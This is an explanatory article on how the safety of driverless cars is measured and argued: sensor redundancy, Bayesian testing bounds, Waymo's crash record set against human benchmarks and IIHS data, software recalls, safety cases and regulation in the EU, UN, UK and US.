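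It also assumes that the car knows what is around it. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that this is the remaining difficulty, because the rules need the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify. They propose a simpler check. The main software has to submit selected lidar readings that show the road ahead is clear, and the sensor signs the readings so that the software cannot fake them. A small program checks this evidence and blocks the planned action if the evidence is insufficient. That program may be simple enough to prove correct, but its check still depends on the sensors being accurate.

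Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy instead. Their target for dangerous sensing mistakes is the same as for deaths, one per billion hours. They divide sensing among three subsystems that use different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. The car then makes a mistake only if two subsystems are wrong at once. If each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are nearly independent, the chance that a given pair fails together is at most cp², where c is 1 for perfect independence. There are three pairs and two kinds of mistake, missing a danger and seeing one that isn't there, so the total is at most

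6cp².

If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, this is 0.6 per billion. The testers then need on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving for each subsystem, which is about 3 million miles instead of 30 billion.

The saving depends almost entirely on c. To stay within the target at this p, c can be no more than about 1.7. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the sensors' errors are nearly independent because the sensors have different weaknesses. Metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras, and bad weather affects cameras but not radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar detect objects that aren't there. They add that a car will slow down in heavy fog, which makes a mistake less dangerous.

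Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much the independence assumption would reduce testing, then tested the assumption on neural networks. For a German car that should be ten times safer than human drivers, with half of the remaining risk reserved for perception, direct testing would take about 15 billion kilometres. Two independent subsystems would need about 260,000 kilometres each, nearly 29,000 times less in total. The researchers then trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, using separate training data, designs and starting points. Even the most different networks made errors with a correlation of about 0.6.

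For rare errors, a correlation of 0.6 means that when one subsystem fails, the other also fails about 60% of the time. If each made one error in 100,000, both would fail together 6 times in a million, instead of once in 10 billion if their errors were independent. The second subsystem would prevent only 40% of the failures, and c would be about 60,000.

These were toy problems with error rates far higher than those of a car's sensors, so 0.6 is not an estimate for a real vehicle. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, the correlation fell, but not enough to produce the expected saving. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce it to zero, but made each network less accurate. Real cameras and radar probably differ much more than the networks in these experiments. But c stays below 1.7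 only if the correlation is below about 7 in a million, and measuring how often two sensors fail together at that level would again take billions of hours.

Some known causes can also affect several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which heat disturbed the calibration of both lidar and radar, and their classification has a separate category for faults that combine. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing structured safety arguments, lists as a possible flaw that sensors may perform poorly in the same situations. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends building one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar, because merging all the data into one picture gives redundancy without independence. Separating the subsystems removes some common causes of failure, such as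 mud on a lens, but both could still misinterpret the same scene.

Carmakers use redundancy without reducing testing by the full amount it could allow. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 system, which drives the car by itself in limited conditions, calculates each of its safety limits from a different sensor and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. But according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car industry's standard for electronic faults lets developers split a safety requirement between redundant channels only if each channel satisfies the original requirement by itself.

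### Confidence from before the test

A Bayesian calculation can also count evidence from before the test, but it needs a prior that gives a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify one in that detail. With few or no deaths in the data, the invented details can decide the answer. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs from the assessor only the probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal and a lower limit on the death rate any car could achieve. The method then finds the prior that fits these beliefs and is least favourable to the car.

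In their example, the goal ε is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to prove is that the car's rate is no worse than the human rate p. If the test sees no deaths, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ the car only just meets the goal, and otherwise it is only just worse than a human driver. The miles n needed for 95% confidence are then

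n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who gives the goal a 50% chance needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. In the last row, someone who is 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver is already 95% sure that it is at least as safe, and needs no test. For someone who starts 90% sure, the 69 million miles only have to raise confidence to 95%. The prior replaces most of the missing evidence, and 90% is a strong belief to hold about a car that has never driven in public.

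By the same theorem, one death during the test would raise the miles this assessor needs from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The standard calculation with one death requires about 435 million. The least favourable prior is now one in which a car that meets the goal almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the test, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below it.

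Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and be verified by conventional methods. They also use this subsystem to justify counting test miles driven before a software update. If the subsystem determines how safe the whole car is, the death rate may stay roughly constant while the machine-learning parts change. They call this a first approximation, because new driving software also changes the situations the subsystem has to handle.

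## What does the driving record show so far?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. That is about the length of the shortest of Kalra and Paddock's tests for deaths, in which a car that killed nobody would need 275 million miles to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's record is long enough to show, by a wide margin, that its cars have fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same city streets, but not yet long enough to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths.

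### Waymo's own comparison

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. It includes every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo publishes rates and differences for the first three rows, and the counts are calculated from those.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
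| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, and a fleet that averaged nearly nine over this distance could have had three with a lot of luck. Even that higher average would be about 85% below the human figure.

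Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) were rear-end collisions. These were 48% less common than for human drivers, while crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common. A careful car can avoid running a red light, but it has much less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For the most serious category of crash, Waymo also requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded anyone as killed or incapacitated.

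The human benchmark takes more work. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. They then count each vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done equally well, but comparing its record with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as bad.

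Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the correction raises the police figure by almost half. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies about 2.56 in police records. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected benchmark and would be 74% below the uncorrected one. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it knows of no good estimate for airbag crashes. If some of those also go unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

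The last step is to weight the benchmark by location. If a city's human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3. For a taxi service that does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. Waymo adjusts each city's rate this way, using the miles its cars drive in each small area.

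The size of Waymo's advantage in each city depends heavily on these adjustments. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, although its cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

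### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, compared Waymo with human drivers by a different method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes involving several companies.

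The three researchers then read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of them had to agree. They judged that 22% of the crashes were reportable or possibly reportable, and they counted the doubtful cases against the driverless cars. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

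| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

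The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, with an interval of 68% to 89%. The Austin result means very little because it is based on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. By June 2026 its cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and Waymo put the reduction in injury crashes there at 84%.

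San Francisco has enough crashes that the gap between the two studies' results needs an explanation. Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo mostly drove within the city. They also did not adjust for where in the city its cars went. Their human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.5, and location probably explains much of the rest. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by either method, 76% fewer on the IIHS figures, but nobody knows exactly how much safer it is than a local driver.

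For all cities together, the two studies get similar results for injury crashes, 81% and 82%, even though their rates are very different. Waymo counts even slight alleged injuries and raises the human rate to allow for unreported injuries. The IIHS researchers excluded slight injuries and did not adjust the human rate. We would not expect the results to match so well if either set of judgements were badly wrong. But both studies use Waymo's own mileage, because no other source exists.

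### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison with human drivers for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a collision of at least five vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, killed one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a pedestrian, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). None of these crashes appears to have been Waymo's fault.

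The calculation includes two of these crashes. It leaves out the Dallas crash, which happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas that Waymo's mileage covers. It counts crashes regardless of fault, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. The count comes from press reports, so it could miss a crash, but reporters are unlikely to overlook a death involving a driverless car.

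With no deaths, the zero-failure bound is 3.0 divided by the miles. One fatal crash raises the 3.0 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives these upper bounds:

| Fatal crashes | Highest rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 per 100 million miles |
| 1 | 1.7 per 100 million miles |
| 2 | 2.3 per 100 million miles |

With no fatal crashes, the upper bound on Waymo's fatality rate would have been about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is RAND's benchmark. The two fatal crashes double that bound, so whether the record shows Waymo to be as safe as human drivers now depends on which drivers we compare it with.

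| Human benchmark | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all American roads, 2013 (Kalra and Paddock) | 3.0 | 43% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, all American roads (Smith) | 4.2 | 21% |
| Drivers in fatal crashes, non-freeway roads in four Waymo areas, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | 6.0 | 6% |

The third row is the closest match because it covers similar roads and counts vehicles the same way as Waymo's record. Human drivers in those areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with that rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage about 6% of the time, so the record just misses the usual 95% standard. With no further fatal crash, it would meet the standard at about 286 million miles, which the fleet should have reached within a month. One more fatal crash would raise the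 requirement to about 350 million miles. This benchmark is also rougher than Waymo's own because it includes lorries and motorcycles and isn't weighted by location.

Waymo's record shows a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but two fatal crashes where we would expect six. Both fatal crashes fit Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of its three. Among human drivers, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. The numbers are too small to establish that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%, particularly if most of the remaining serious crashes are caused by other drivers at high speed.

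Waymo offers simulation as evidence in the meantime. In its reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

### Is the comparison fair?

Some analysts object that Waymo has chosen easy driving, because its cars stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark partly adjusts for this by using the same counties and types of road. It can't adjust for night driving, because Waymo has no human mileage by time of day. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison, because night driving is riskier and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. The cities in the record get little snow, so the data don't show how the cars handle it.

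The record also leaves out many places where Waymo now operates. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas, but Waymo's comparison covers five. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

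Another objection is that Waymo supplies the data. The company has a reason to make its record look good, but the law requires it to report crashes, and it publishes its crash list and mileage for anyone to check. Overstated mileage could explain away the IIHS result only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the distance it claims.

The company also writes the crash descriptions, which are easier to slant. The newsletter Understanding AI read the reports on all 45 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between mid-February and mid-August 2025. In 24 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, and in 7, another vehicle rear-ended a moving one. Of the 41 crashes that involved a driving mistake, 37 seemed mostly or entirely someone else's fault. Of the four that involved no driving mistake, one happened when a Waymo's wheel fell off and three when a passenger opened a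 door into a passing bicycle or scooter.

Waymo's injury figures look better partly because some of its cars were empty when they crashed. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of these, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with passengers. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

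The human average also includes impaired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept it as a comparison with how people actually drive, but say that a crash rate below it does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough illustration, if three-quarters of human crashes would disappear with every driver sober and alert, the benchmark for serious crashes would fall from 58 to about 15, still well above Waymo's 3. The benchmark for all injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 256, and Waymo's 183 would be only about 29% lower.

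Data also exist for a stricter benchmark, human drivers of newer cars. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurance company Swiss Re did in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of models from 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human drivers in general.

### One record, many versions of the software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Littlewood's conservative rule is to count only the miles driven since the last change, which would exclude nearly all of them. Waymo argues that pooling the miles is justified because smaller samples have less statistical power, and because researchers routinely combine data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems to estimate the effect of the technology. It uses a separate approval process to judge whether a particular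 release is safe.

Much of the record comes from recent software versions. The fleet had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, so it drove nearly two-thirds of the total in the following year. Waymo's last two updates allow a rough check on the newest miles. In March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or 94% fewer, which implies 3 crashes instead of 50. By June the figures were 3 and 58. In the 51 million miles between the updates, human drivers would have had about 8 serious crashes, and Waymo apparently had none. Late police reports could change this, but it's good evidence that the older miles aren't making the newer software look safer than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69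 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew.

Pooling is more likely to hide a bad release if it ran only briefly. One faulty group of releases, which later led to a recall, began on 20 August 2025 and ended before the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. At the fleet's average pace in that half of the year, those eleven weeks amount to about 31 million miles, or 11% of the pooled record. If the injury crash rate had been 1.20 per million miles in those weeks, twice the rate of 0.60 at all other times, the pooled rate would be 0.67, the figure Waymo publishes.

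A large fleet can test each software release on its own, but only for common events. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new version must drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it does better than human drivers. Waymo's fleet covers that in less than four weeks. For fatal crashes, even with the high benchmark from the IIHS data, the version would need about 136 million miles without one, which takes eight months at the same pace. Waymo will usually have changed the software again by then.

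### Failures that the averages missed

In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Suppose that Uber's test cars had driven 5 million miles without a death before then. The zero-failure bound would have been 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate, so the clean record would have been almost no evidence about whether the cars could kill someone. The death was much stronger evidence about their safety, because cars as safe as human drivers would have only about a 5% chance of causing a death in 5 million miles.

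In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. The Cruise car struck her and then dragged her, probably injuring her further. A table of crashes would list one serious injury whether the car dragged her or stopped and stayed where it was. The average therefore leaves out what the car did after the collision, which was the part its software controlled. According to Teoh and colleagues, the Uber and Cruise crashes were each enough to shut down a driverless programme. They also cite a consent order that NHTSA reached with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash. Crash rates depend on accurate reports, and companies have the most reason to misreport the crashes that would damage them most.

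Waymo's cars have broken school-bus laws without causing a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its arm. According to Good Morning America, Austin's school district recorded at least 19 such incidents from August 2025, with no reported injuries. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

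Waymo's crash rates were just as good with this fault as without it. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that the company cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the recall. That record is a fair summary of Waymo's average risk to pedestrians, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a child getting off a bus. By the rule of three, nineteen violations without an injury are compatible with a chance of injury as high as about 15% per violation. To measure the fault, we would have to count violations per stopped bus, and we would learn more from a few hours of testing with a real bus than from a million ordinary miles.

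Fixing the fault was not simple either. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say it had updated the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining another incident from 12 January 2026, a month after the recall.

More such faults followed in 2026. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 of its driving systems because the software could slow and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). Another recall concerned cars driving at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", after three of them entered a closed construction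 zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not have counted these freeway faults even if they had caused crashes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department acted partly because the incidents continued after Waymo's earlier corrections. The ban will stay until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

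## How is a driverless car approved before its record exists?

Waymo had to decide whether its cars could drive without a human years before it had a record of 271 million miles. Waymo (2020) reported over 20 million self-driven miles, nearly all with a safety driver on board, and over 15 billion simulated miles. Even if the safety drivers had never intervened, 20 million miles without a death would have shown only that the death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate.

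Before a driverless car has a driving record, companies rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They also release the cars in stages to limit the harm from a mistake in the argument.

### What goes into a safety case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, gives developers a minimum list of topics to cover but lets them decide how to set out their safety argument. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo sets out its own.

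A safety case starts with its context, which covers the vehicle, the support staff and procedures, the number of cars, and the conditions in which the cars may drive, known to engineers as the operational design domain. A case for 50 cars in dry suburbs doesn't cover 5,000 cars in a snowy city.

Then they list what could go wrong. Some hazards come from the car's physical design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Some come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist, and some come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

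For each method of evaluating the car, the developers set an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as safe enough. They then have to argue that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. With each argument, they record the limits of the evidence and the alternatives they rejected.

Here is an invented fragment for the school-bus problem that led to Waymo's 2025 recall:

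| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Illegal passing of stopped school buses poses no unreasonable risk |
| Criterion | Fewer than 1 violation per 1,000 stopped buses |
| Why the criterion is reasonable | A fleet that meets 100 stopped buses a week would average less than one violation in ten weeks, and in separate tests the car stops for a dummy child who steps out from behind the bus |
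| Evidence that the car meets it | 3,000 staged encounters on a track with no violation |
| Limits | Two models of bus, all in daylight |
| Rejected alternative | Counting injured children, because injuries are too rare to measure before release |

The zero-failure bound works here because the question is narrow enough to test with 3,000 staged encounters. With no failures, these support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. But they provide no evidence about a third model of bus or about encounters at dusk. A reviewer who reads the limits could ask for more tests, or keep the cars away from school routes until the company has done them.

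*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release. Waymo compares the car's driving in dangerous scenes with that of a model of an attentive driver, and compares the car's predicted crash rate with that of human drivers. It also checks how well the car follows traffic rules, how often it blocks the road and how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists. Some criteria apply to the staff's work, such as whether they have dealt with every serious bug. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all these risks into one number, so senior staff weigh the results together. A committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

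A persuasive safety case can be written for a bad car. The 2023 paper concedes that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS [automated driving system]". It also cites Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, who warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Waymo lists limits and rejected alternatives partly in response to this problem. It also has different people write the safety case and run the tests, although they all work for Waymo.

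Outsiders can't check the result, because Waymo has published its method but not its full safety case or the numerical targets for the twelve criteria. The process can also miss problems. The criteria published in May 2025 included success rates per encounter for important traffic rules, but the software Waymo released that August still drove past stopped school buses.

### Starting small

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, who prevents many crashes, so it is hard to know how many there would have been without one. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done by itself. Waymo's predicted crash rate combines real crashes with these simulated ones.

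The company then removes the driver from a few cars in a limited area, and adds cars and places as the record grows. Waymo had published results from its first million driverless miles by March 2023 and had driven 56.7 million by January 2025. When Waymo's safety board approves new software, the board also decides how quickly to install it across the fleet, how many miles to allow, how to divide those miles between cities, and whether to permit driving in new conditions such as denser fog.

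Suppose a new car has ten times as many serious crashes as human drivers, or 2.1 per million miles, and the company doesn't know. About 1.4 million miles would probably be enough to show that the car is worse than a human driver, by the same arithmetic as for a fleet with ten times the human death rate. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 100 cars cover that distance in about three and a half months and 10,000 cars cover it in about a day.

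The expected harm up to that point is the same for both fleets, but the larger fleet causes more harm while the company is finding out. If the company takes 30 days to collect the police reports, understand the fault and stop the cars, the 100 cars will average 0.9 serious crashes in that time and the 10,000 cars will average 86.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how fast to expand. After N miles without a serious crash, the rate could still be as high as 3/N, so the next n miles could bring as many as 3n/N serious crashes on average.

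| Miles so far without a serious crash | Highest rate compatible with the record, per million miles | Serious crashes at that rate if the next stage doubles the total | Serious crashes at that rate if the next stage is 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| 4 million | 0.75 | 3 | 75 |
| 14 million | 0.21 (the human rate) | 3 | 21 |

A company that doubles its total mileage at each stage never risks more than about three serious crashes before it can review the results. Starting from one million miles, it would pass 250 million after eight stages. A real fleet would have some serious crashes, since other drivers cause many of them, and each would be a reason to expand more slowly.

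Expanding in stages only works if the next stage resembles the ones before it. A clean record on city streets doesn't put an upper limit on the crash rate on freeways, so a company that adds freeways has to start again with a few cars there. Waymo, for example, has had trouble with freeway construction zones.

### What the rules require in late 2026

European and British regulators decide whether a type of driverless vehicle may go on sale or into service, while American companies largely make that decision themselves.

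*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in a car park. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk is no higher than with a human-driven vehicle doing a similar job. Officials audit the company's safety procedures, check its documents and run their own tests.

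Many of the requirements concern particular scenes. At up to 60 km/h, for example, the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking speed. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid a crash whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/2b + 0.25 seconds,

where v is the closing speed and b is the car's braking, set at 6 metres per second squared for most vehicles. The quarter of a second allows for the brakes to respond. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the limit is 1.64 seconds. A car that fails this test has no defence in a good crash rate elsewhere.

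A footnote in the EU's 2022 text gives its only figure for average safety, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures. It is about half Germany's rate of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, which is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 50 km/h. Showing by driving alone that cars meet the EU's figure would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each covering 80,000 kilometres a year, would need more than 12 years to drive that long.

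EU rules limit each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU law. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 and lifted the limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026). Cars move slowly in car parks, so car parks are a sensible place to allow large numbers first.

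On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must make a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to a report of the forum's March session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The forum also adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects Canada to update its own standards in the coming years. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring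 federation (FIA), welcomes the rules but treats them as a beginning and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

The British government expects the UN regulation to come into force in early 2027. It is also writing its own safety principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) would require a driverless car to be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, a standard British law already applies to people. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

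The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. It expects British fleets to be too small in the short to medium term to show whether they meet such a target, the same problem Kalra and Paddock found. Officials will instead look at behaviour, such as whether the car anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, under which the system would have to drive as well as someone good enough to train as a driving examiner.

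The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is less certain for software than for people. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people who handle ordinary traffic well usually know not to drive into a flooded road. Software can handle ordinary traffic for millions of miles and still drive into one, as Waymo's 2026 recall showed.

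In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires those vehicles to pose no unreasonable risk. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and seek a recall. States can add their own conditions, and California used its powers to take Waymo off the freeways. In 2021, Waymo told the federal government that new rules should begin by having manufacturers certify their own detailed safety cases. Companies would then put more of their reasoning in writing, but they would still be judging their own arguments.

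### How safe is safe enough?

All these rules leave room for disagreement about whether a regulator should accept a car because it has fewer crashes than people do.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), is among those who think it isn't enough for a driverless car to be safer than human drivers on average. On this view, a car is unacceptable if it fails in ways that a careful driver would not. We already treat human drivers this way. Someone who drives past a stopped school bus can't avoid a fine by pointing to 30 years without a crash.

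An average can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%. Britain's draft principles rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

The opposing argument is that delay also causes deaths. Kalra and Groves estimate that it could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths over 30 years. Nobody can name the people an early release would save, but their lives matter as much as the life of a pedestrian killed by a driverless car.

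The number of lives lost by waiting depends on how much the cars would drive. At the 2013 death rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars covering 500 million miles a year would save about one life a year if it were 20% safer than human drivers. If such cars did a tenth of all American driving, they would save about 650 lives a year and cover the 11 billion miles needed to prove a 20% improvement in about two weeks. Keeping a fleet small while the company investigates a fault would therefore lead to few extra deaths, provided this doesn't delay the later expansion by years. Supporters of early release worry about that delay, because each year of it could mean hundreds more deaths.

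In one British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. More recently, companies told the government that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way. The government chose careful and competent partly because it is higher than the standard of average driving, and partly because it feared that asking for more would delay the safety benefits.

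Favarò and colleagues call the choice between average safety and behaviour in single events a "false choice", because Waymo requires evidence of both. That works as long as the two kinds of evidence agree, but if a car has excellent average safety and a fault that no careful driver would have, someone still has to decide whether it stays on the road.

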